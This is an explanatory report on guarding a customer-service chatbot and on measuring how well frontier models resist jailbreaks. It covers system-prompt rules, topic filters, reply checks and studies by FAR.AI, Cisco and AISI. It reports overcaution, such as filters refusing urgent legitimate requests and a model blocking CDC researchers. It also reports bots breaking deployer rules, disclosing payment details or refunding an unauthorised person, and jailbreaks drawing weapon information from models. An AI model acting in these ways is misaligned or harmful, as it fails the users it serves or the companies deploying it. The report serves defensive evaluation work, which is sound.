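### Reducing the chance of a bad reply

The airline first has to decide how much the bot should do. A narrow task leaves fewer subjects for the bot to get wrong and makes it easier to define what is off topic. The airline could also narrow the audience, as McCallum suggests, by asking for a booking reference before the chat opens. That would deter casual pranksters but also shut out people who haven't bought a ticket, so it suits a refund bot better than a sales bot.

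The airline then writes its rules into the system prompt. This works quite well against ordinary customers. When Varshney and colleagues put each company's rules in the system prompt, six models clearly broke them in response to only 0.2% to 3.9% of single forbidden requests. The researchers then had another model plan conversations to make the bot break the rules, with up to five strategies per rule and seven messages per conversation. At least one strategy succeeded for 25% of the rules with GPT-4o, and for 84% with the small model Qwen3-8B. The length of the conversation wasn't the main cause, since on five of the six models a forbidden request worked no better after a few innocent messages than when asked outright. The AI judge that scored the replies agreed only moderately with human annotators, so these figures are rough, but a system prompt is clearly much weaker against a determined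 prankster than against a customer who strays off topic.

Wording the system prompt more firmly doesn't seem to help much. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Compass*, built chatbots for eight imaginary organisations, including a car maker whose bot must not discuss competitors, and found that adding an instruction to refuse immediately barely changed the results. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, had more success with a reminder, placed after each user's message, to go back to the system prompt. With it, Llama 3.3 70B refused 85% of disguised off-topic questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. But the reminder also made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of legitimate questions, up from 3%, so a company would have to test it on its own model.

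### Detecting off-topic messages

A separate classifier can check whether each message is relevant to the bot's task before the main model answers. OpenAI has published a demonstration airline bot with such a check. If a user asks it for a poem about strawberries, it replies that it can only answer questions about airline travel.

Before launch, a company has no real conversations on which to train such a classifier. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, worked around this for Singapore's government technology agency. They had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, some on topic and some not, and trained small classifiers on a sample. On 17,201 pairs kept back for testing, the best classifier scored 0.99 for both precision and recall. GPT-4o, instructed to refuse off-topic messages, scored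 0.94 for precision and 0.97 for recall. These scores probably overstate real-world performance, since a model wrote the test messages too.

*CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024), an earlier NVIDIA study, found that distractions written by people are harder to catch than those written by a model. GPT-4 Turbo deflected 74% of the distractions written by a GPT-4 model, but only 52.5% of those written by two human experts. People tend to change the subject more gradually. For example, after a bot confirms a flight to Miami, a question about the best beaches nearby is less obviously off topic than a request for a book recommendation, and an airline might even want its bot to answer the beach question.

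Newer models are better at refusing off-topic questions, though not all of them. Lei and colleagues turned each model into 21 single-purpose bots and asked them exam questions on unrelated subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 refused at least 95% of these, even when the researchers reworded them to resemble the bot's subject. GPT-5 refused 98% of the plain questions but only 63% of the disguised ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that a company might choose to save money, refused only 8% of the plain ones.

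Forbidden subjects close to the company's business are harder to handle. Choi and colleagues tested a small model as a filter that allowed or blocked each message before it reached the chatbot. The table shows how often GPT-5 gave the right kind of response with and without the filter.

| Request | Right response | System prompt only | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly allowed | Answer | 99.8% | 94.7% |
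| Allowed, but looks forbidden | Answer | 96.6% | 37.2% |
| Plainly forbidden | Refuse | 13.0% | 96.7% |
| Forbidden, but disguised | Refuse | 3.3% | 54.2% |

The 13% seems to contradict Varshney and colleagues, who found few violations with a system prompt. This is partly because Choi and colleagues counted only explicit refusals as correct, so a bot that steered the customer to a permitted subject without refusing could fail. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The rate for a real company probably lies between the rates in the two studies.

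The filter's drawback is harder to discount, because it blocked most of the legitimate requests that looked suspicious. In one of these, a user tells a healthcare provider's bot that a colleague has collapsed clutching their chest, and asks for the emergency cardiac unit's number. This resembles a request for a diagnosis, but the user only wants contact details. A similar case for the airline might be a passenger asking whether insulin can go in hand luggage.

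A company that can afford it can also train an open model to refuse forbidden requests. Choi and colleagues trained one on seven of their eight industries and tested it on the eighth, telecoms. The share of disguised forbidden requests it refused rose from zero to about 60%, with little loss on legitimate ones.

### Checking the replies

A filter on incoming messages can't catch a bad reply to a legitimate question, and such replies are common. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 real exchanges from one company's chatbots, and human reviewers judged 17.4% of the replies wrong. The error rate was 9.4% when one company rule applied and 29.0% when several did. Nine recent models tested in simulated companies also made errors on requests involving several rules, at rates from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. In one failure, a bot correctly reported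 the status of a bag but also confirmed sensitive payment details.

The airline can have a second model compare each draft with company policy before the customer sees it. Airbnb's support assistant runs classifiers on both the user's messages and its own drafts, according to QCon SF's *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent*. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) describes free tools that let a company set up such checks itself, for example against a rude tone or the disclosure of internal policies.

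Liu and colleagues' scoring system gives an idea of how well an output check might work. They tested it on 200 replies, 115 of which people had marked as wrong. Gemini 3 Flash caught 26% of the wrong replies when given the company's full list of rules, and 70% when given instead a short list of what the reply to that particular question must include and avoid. GPT-5.5, with the same short lists, caught all 115 but also rejected 45% of the correct replies. An airline can't write a list for every possible question, but it could write one for each of the few dozen that matter most, such as refunds and lost bags.

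### Fixed answers for prices and refunds

The airline can answer questions about prices and refunds without generated text. The model identifies what the customer is asking, and ordinary software supplies the approved wording or looks up the figure. In the Moffatt case, a fixed answer copied from Air Canada's policy page would have prevented its mistake.

The rules are often simple enough for this. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test built around simulated customer service, includes an airline that may offer a travel certificate to some customers who complain about a cancelled flight:

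certificate = $100 × number of passengers

Compensation for a delay is $50 per passenger, available only after the bot has changed or cancelled the booking. Customers qualify only if they have silver or gold status, travel insurance or a business-class ticket. A program can check all this against the booking, and arguing with it makes no difference. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a customer who wants to cancel because of a social event and keeps asking for an exception. The decision still depends on the reservation, for instance whether the customer booked within the past 24 hours.

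Fixed answers can sound stiff, and staff have to keep them up to date. An outdated one gives every customer the same wrong information.

### Limiting what a bad reply can cost

The simulated airline in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) gives its bot tools to cancel bookings and send certificates by itself. A more cautious airline would let its bot only submit a request, and have separate software check the booking before any money moves. Someone who posed as a manager, as Colin Fraser did with the Chevrolet dealer's bot, would then get only a written reply.

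That sentence could still embarrass the airline, or leave it owing money to an honest customer who relied on it, as happened to Air Canada. A company that takes away its bot's authority therefore still needs to make sure the bot's answers are right.

Handing the conversation to a human makes a bad reply less likely and less harmful, because staff can take over a doubtful case or repair a mistake. A working handover might have prevented DPD's poem. Models are not very good at deciding when to hand over. In Liu and colleagues' tests, error rates on requests that called for a transfer ranged from 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.2. One bot went ahead with a refund requested by a passenger's spouse when it should have sent the case to staff. It seems safer for software to force the transfer in certain cases, such as when the customer asks for a person or the bot has refused twice.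 Forced transfers take up staff time, though, and the airline presumably bought the bot to reduce that.

A company can fix problems sooner if it reviews its chatbot's logs. McCallum recommends reading samples of what customers type and what the bot replies. A sudden rise in one odd prompt may mean that somebody has found a weakness and shared it. Airbnb's system also acts against repeat offenders, which is easier for a company whose customers log in.

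The airline also needs a plan for withdrawing the bot, which DPD and Fullpath both had to do. It should decide who can do this outside office hours and what customers will see instead, because the bot may be dealing with thousands of stranded passengers at the time. Switching off only the generated text, while keeping the fixed answers and a way to reach a human, would do less damage than removing the chat window.

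### When strictness harms the brand

A refusal can also lose the company goodwill. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 replies each from an AI system, some correct, some false and, for most participants, some refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Refusals did not lead people to rate the system's other answers as more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

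These were general-knowledge questions with nothing at stake. A passenger who misses a refund because of a false answer will be much angrier than one the bot refused to help, so the result doesn't justify letting the airline's bot guess. It does suggest that customers won't admire a bot for being strict.

The right degree of strictness depends on the subject. Suppose a detector estimates a probability *p* that a message is off topic. If *R* is the average cost of refusing a genuine customer and *H* is the average cost of answering an off-topic message, refusing is worthwhile when

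p × H > (1 − p) × R, or p > R / (R + H)

To illustrate with invented figures, if a wrongful refusal costs the company $2 in goodwill and writing an off-topic poem costs it 10 cents, the bot should refuse only when the detector's estimated probability that a message is off topic is above 95%. If the message might draw the bot into giving medical advice, at an average cost of $50, the bot should refuse when that probability is above 4%.

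A company might tolerate off-topic replies that are harmless. A Python program from a car dealer's bot hurts nobody, and a few lines about Miami's beaches might help sell a ticket. The bot can also respond without fully answering or refusing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) distinguishes five kinds of reply, including redirecting the user and giving general information without specific guidance.

Lei and colleagues disagree, arguing that a bot which answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control", and that this may be a sign of more serious failures, such as Air Canada's. The comparison is poor because Air Canada's bot was answering a question about fares, which was its job. Their experiments are stronger evidence. After a human-resources bot running on Llama 3.3 had answered one disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate for others fell from 69% to 3%. However,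 the bot had been instructed to refuse such questions, and they did not test whether a bot allowed to make small talk would show a similar drop.

Harmless replies can also attract users who are more likely to cause harm, as happened at Chevrolet of Watsonville after its chatbot wrote a Python program for Chris White. The airline could reasonably let its bot answer a stray question briefly and return to the booking, while keeping its strictest checks for money, health, politics, competitors and the airline itself. These checks would allow the poem about strawberries but block one about the airline's lost luggage.

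## How well do current safeguards hold, and how is that measured?

Two tests of leading chatbots, both made public in the last week of July 2026, produced seemingly conflicting results. The non-profit FAR.AI attacked four models and found that two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted everything it tried. Researchers at Cisco got information about biological weapons out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The two teams used different attacks and different definitions of success, and such choices can affect a result as much as the model does.

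### Who decides that an attack worked?

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the prohibited output. If *S* is 1 for an attempt that works and 0 for one that fails, the rate over *N* attempts is

attack success rate = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and found that 20 evaluated attacks by this number alone.

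A test can produce many thousands of replies, so researchers usually judge them with software, and the measured success rate can depend heavily on which software they use. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven small open models and judged the replies in two ways. One program looked for stock refusal phrases and counted almost everything else as a success. By that method, the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 40.8%. When a language model assessed the content of the same replies, the rate was 18.4%, or 0.4% if only plainly usable harmful content counted.

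Mismatched apostrophes caused much of the gap. The program's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, but Llama often used curly ones, so the program counted 49 of Llama's refusals as successful jailbreaks. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated either judge against human judgments, so even the lower figures are provisional.

Automated judges can be much more accurate than this. The best one that Xu and colleagues tested, a group of models that assess a reply from several angles, came within 0.34 percentage points of the success rate that human judges found. A single safety classifier was off by 8.33 points but ran 47 times faster. Models often judged badly because a reply opened with a word like "sure" or included the harmful content in a story.

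### Why a low success rate can mislead

A success rate usually describes one attempt, but an attacker can make many. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% over 100 attempts and more than 99% over 500. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, and a test with one attempt per question would have recorded only that refusal. The experts then had a program send thousands of prompts, and the chatbot eventually supplied a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

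For a company worried about its brand, what counts is the number of attempts by all its customers together. Suppose a shop's chatbot has a million users a year, one in 1,000 of them tries to embarrass it, and each of those makes ten attempts. If an attempt works once in 1,000 times, the expected number of successes is

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 10 × 0.001 = 10

The chance of getting through the year without a successful jailbreak is about 1 in 22,000, and any user who succeeds can publish a screenshot. Banning people after a few suspicious messages helps against someone who needs hundreds of attempts to get a weapon recipe, but it hardly helps here, because the attempts come from a thousand different people.

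These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is only sometimes realistic. Xu and colleagues measured how much an attack's results vary by writing ten versions of it for each question and calculating the standard deviation. Zero means that every version did equally well, and 0.5 is the maximum. The steadiest of their 13 attacks averaged 0.03 and the least steady 0.44. If a steady attack has failed ten times, an eleventh attempt will probably fail too, but an unsteady one may still succeed.

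### What does a jailbreak cost?

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI measured resistance to jailbreaks in dollars. It collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published research, code and online forums, which can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

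The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Because running every attack on every request would have cost too much, they first tried each attack on eight requests per area. They tried the attacks that worked on at least half of those on another 24 requests, then ran the ones that passed that round on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in an area.

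| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

A test without jailbreaks would have missed most of this difference. In chemistry and explosives, for example, every model refused almost all requests made without a jailbreak.

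If testing one attack costs *c* and a share *q* of attacks work, an attacker has to test 1/*q* of them on average to find the first that works, so the estimated cost is *c*/*q*. Timm and colleagues also corrected for jailbreaks that largely duplicate each other.

When no attack works, *q* may be zero or merely small, so the test can give only a minimum cost. If 0.3% of all the possible attacks worked on Claude Fable 5, the chance of picking 1,000 at random and missing every one would be

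0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A share of 0.3% is unlikely but possible, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000 working jailbreaks. All 500 expert attacks failed, which makes a share that high less plausible. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's plainer account of the test, calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

The automated judge probably made all four models look somewhat safer than they are. On 600 replies that FAR.AI's staff had also read, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At those error rates, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% mark. This estimate is rough because the judge presumably misses vague answers more often than thorough ones. The judge also didn't check whether the answers were correct.

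The ranking looks fairly solid. The gap between the two pairs of models is too large for judging errors to explain, and the security company F5 (2026) also put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom when it added them to its own ranking that August. However, a company's newer model is not always safer than its older one. The red-teamer's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other four areas.

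### What a fixed list of attacks leaves out

FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance. Some included a follow-up message, but that was scripted too, so the attacks weren't adjusted in response to the model's replies, as a human attacker's would be.

Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from chatbots by gradually steering conversations around the models' restrictions. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports success rates of up to 88%. The typical rate may have been much lower, and "information about biological weapons" could cover anything from history to a usable method. The finding that no model fully resisted is more informative than the 88%, because it includes chatbots from the two companies whose models had resisted in FAR.AI's test.

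AISI gives its experts even more freedom and records how long they take. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed ten minutes to get reliable answers about biological misuse from the older system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get them from the newer one. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. Part of the difference is that a publicly known weakness still worked on the older system, while the newer one required a new attack, which another person could have repeated in minutes if it had been published.

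AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Its standard for success is stricter than FAR.AI's in one respect, because it requires answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The time required also depends heavily on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have worked hardest on biology, which may also be easier to guard because fewer innocent people ask the same questions. AISI also compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance in a public attack competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters much more.

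The latest figure is for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in spring 2026. Digital Today reports that AISI's experts needed about six hours to get past its safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, their jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, even when the model worked as an agent over many steps. The six hours for cyberattacks and seven for biology are not directly comparable, and each figure comes from a single effort by unusually skilled people. Another team might have succeeded much sooner, or given up after trying for much longer.

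### The average attack and the best one

Xu and colleagues' *SoK* also includes a large comparison of attacks and defences called the Security Cube. It scores each attack on success, consistency, cost and how well it works on other models, and each defence on how much it stops, its cost and how much it worsens ordinary answers. The researchers tested 13 published attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The models are now old, but the results clearly show that an average can hide variation.

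| Model | Average success rate of 13 attacks | Success rate of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 16.8% | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 35.1% | 73.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.2% | 95.0% |

An attacker who can try all 13 attacks will use the one that works best, so the right-hand column better shows how vulnerable a model is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks second on the average and fourth on the best attack. One attack worked on it 1% of the time and another worked 79.5% of the time.

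To see whether an attack depends on the faults of one model, Xu and colleagues borrowed a formula that economists use to measure monopoly. If an attack's success rates on the ten models are *α₁* to *α₁₀* and *A* is their sum, its concentration is

(α₁/A)² + (α₂/A)² + … + (α₁₀/A)²

An attack that worked on only one model would score 1, and one that worked equally well on all ten would score 0.10. The 13 attacks scored between 0.11 and 0.16, so none was specific to one company's model. A jailbreak that works on one chatbot may therefore also work on others.

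For defences, the usual measure is the share of successful attacks that a defence stops:

defence success rate = (rate without the defence − rate with it) / rate without it

Xu and colleagues tested five defences on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and scored each by the percentage by which it reduced an attack's success rate. A cut from 60% to 6% scores 90%, as does a cut from 10% to 1%. The best defence reads the model's internal activity and blocks suspicious prompts before the model answers. It prevented nearly all successes for most attacks, but only 46% on Llama and 32% on Mistral when the attack was spread over several turns. A safety reminder in the system prompt prevented 94% of one persuasive attack's successes on Llama, but about 1% on Mistral. Another defence, which rewrites replies, added about 30 seconds to each one and made some correct answers wrong.

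A company therefore can't assume that a defence tested on one model will work on another. Xu and colleagues add that defences that read a model's internal activity still need testing against attackers who know about them and try to evade them.

### Opposite results for the same model

AISI's experts took about six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it among their 1,500 attacks. The most likely reason is that AISI's experts could react to what the model did. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues left out this technique and others that learn from a model's replies, because running them at scale would have cost too much. OpenAI may also have fixed the weakness before FAR.AI's test in late June, since AISI tells developers what it finds.

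Tests of Claude Fable 5 show how much an attacker's skill matters. SC Media reports that a bug bounty before the model's launch drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular, fairly simple tasks. But according to CNAS, AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges with the same model within hours. A few specialists may therefore reveal more in a day than 100,000 attempts by people who mostly try familiar tricks.

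GPT-5.6 Sol held against all of FAR.AI's attacks but refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, probably because the tests covered different parts of the system. OpenAI gives the 59% figure when discussing how it trains the model to refuse, so the figure seems to leave out the classifiers around the model. FAR.AI sent its attacks through the same interface that paying customers use, where a classifier can block a reply even if the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI's set may also be harder, since the company has collected jailbreaks for years and knows which ones work on its models.

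GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after FAR.AI's test, refused 91.5% of the time on the same set. OpenAI says the model is also more robust over long exchanges. This is a large improvement, but with an 8.5% failure rate, eight independent attempts would still have about a 50% chance of at least one success. These figures are weaker evidence than an outside test would be, because they come from OpenAI's own test, and a developer can train a model on the kinds of attack in its own collection.

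Testers' access can also make safeguards look easier to defeat than they would be for a criminal. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models it tested, and a criminal who did the same from one account might lose the account long before finding a jailbreak. None of these tests measures how well account monitoring works.

### Safety bought with refusals

A chatbot that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so a test of resistance must also measure the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards block. FAR.AI's ranking doesn't include this share.

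Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and a model that won't discuss lab results is naturally hard to jailbreak into discussing pathogens. Strictness can't be the whole explanation for its resistance to FAR.AI's attacks, because Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic guarded with a smaller safety margin, also resisted all of them. Strict safeguards can also seriously disrupt legitimate work. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the American public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak.

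Niloy and Rahaman's most effective defence, a reminder in the system prompt, cut the attack success rate on two models by 40 percentage points. But they also didn't measure how many harmless requests it made the models refuse, so a company couldn't use their results to weigh the added protection against that drawback.

### Tests for embarrassing outputs

FAR.AI, Cisco and AISI all tested whether models would give out dangerous information, so a retailer can learn little from their results about whether its chatbot will swear or agree to sell a car for $1. Davies separates universal jailbreaks from one-off cases in which a model says something toxic. That makes sense for a security agency, because building a weapon takes many correct answers. A prankster needs only one bad reply for a screenshot, so an attack that worked on a quarter of requests would be more than enough, but FAR.AI's count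 would not include it.

Some benchmarks measure off-context outputs by testing whether a bot keeps to its deployer's rules. Lei and colleagues used off-topic questions, Varshney and colleagues tested 300 business bots, and Choi and colleagues used eight imaginary organisations. Varshney and colleagues came closest to a jailbreak test, because they had a model plan whole conversations to make each bot break a rule. All three benchmarks count broken rules but don't measure how much each one matters, so giving a customer a harmless recipe counts the same as insulting her.

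Weighing the failures would be difficult because people disagree about what is embarrassing. Two FAR.AI staff members who judged the same replies for dangerous content had an agreement of 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The people who judged reputational harm for Babakov and colleagues reached 0.65 on a similar scale. A reply that would embarrass a bank might also be good publicity for a comedy club, so a general benchmark can't measure how embarrassing a failure would be for either.

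A company can test its own bot instead, with its own list of replies it would hate to see in a newspaper. It will need a lot of attempts. If the true failure rate is *p*, the number of attempts without a failure needed to rule that rate out with 95% confidence is roughly

n ≈ 3 / p

Three thousand attempts without an embarrassing reply would therefore show only that the bot probably fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. A failure rate just below that would still mean nearly ten embarrassing replies a year for the shop with a million users. The test attempts also have to resemble what real pranksters type. The company has to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or someone edits the system prompt. DPD's chatbot, for example, had worked for years before the update that the company blamed for the swearing.
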